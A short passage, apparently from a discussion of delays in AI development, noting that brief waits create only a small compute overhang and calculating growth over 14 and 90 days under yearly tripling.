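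Short waits create a much smaller overhang. Computing power that triples in a year grows by about 4% in 14 days and 31% in 90 days.
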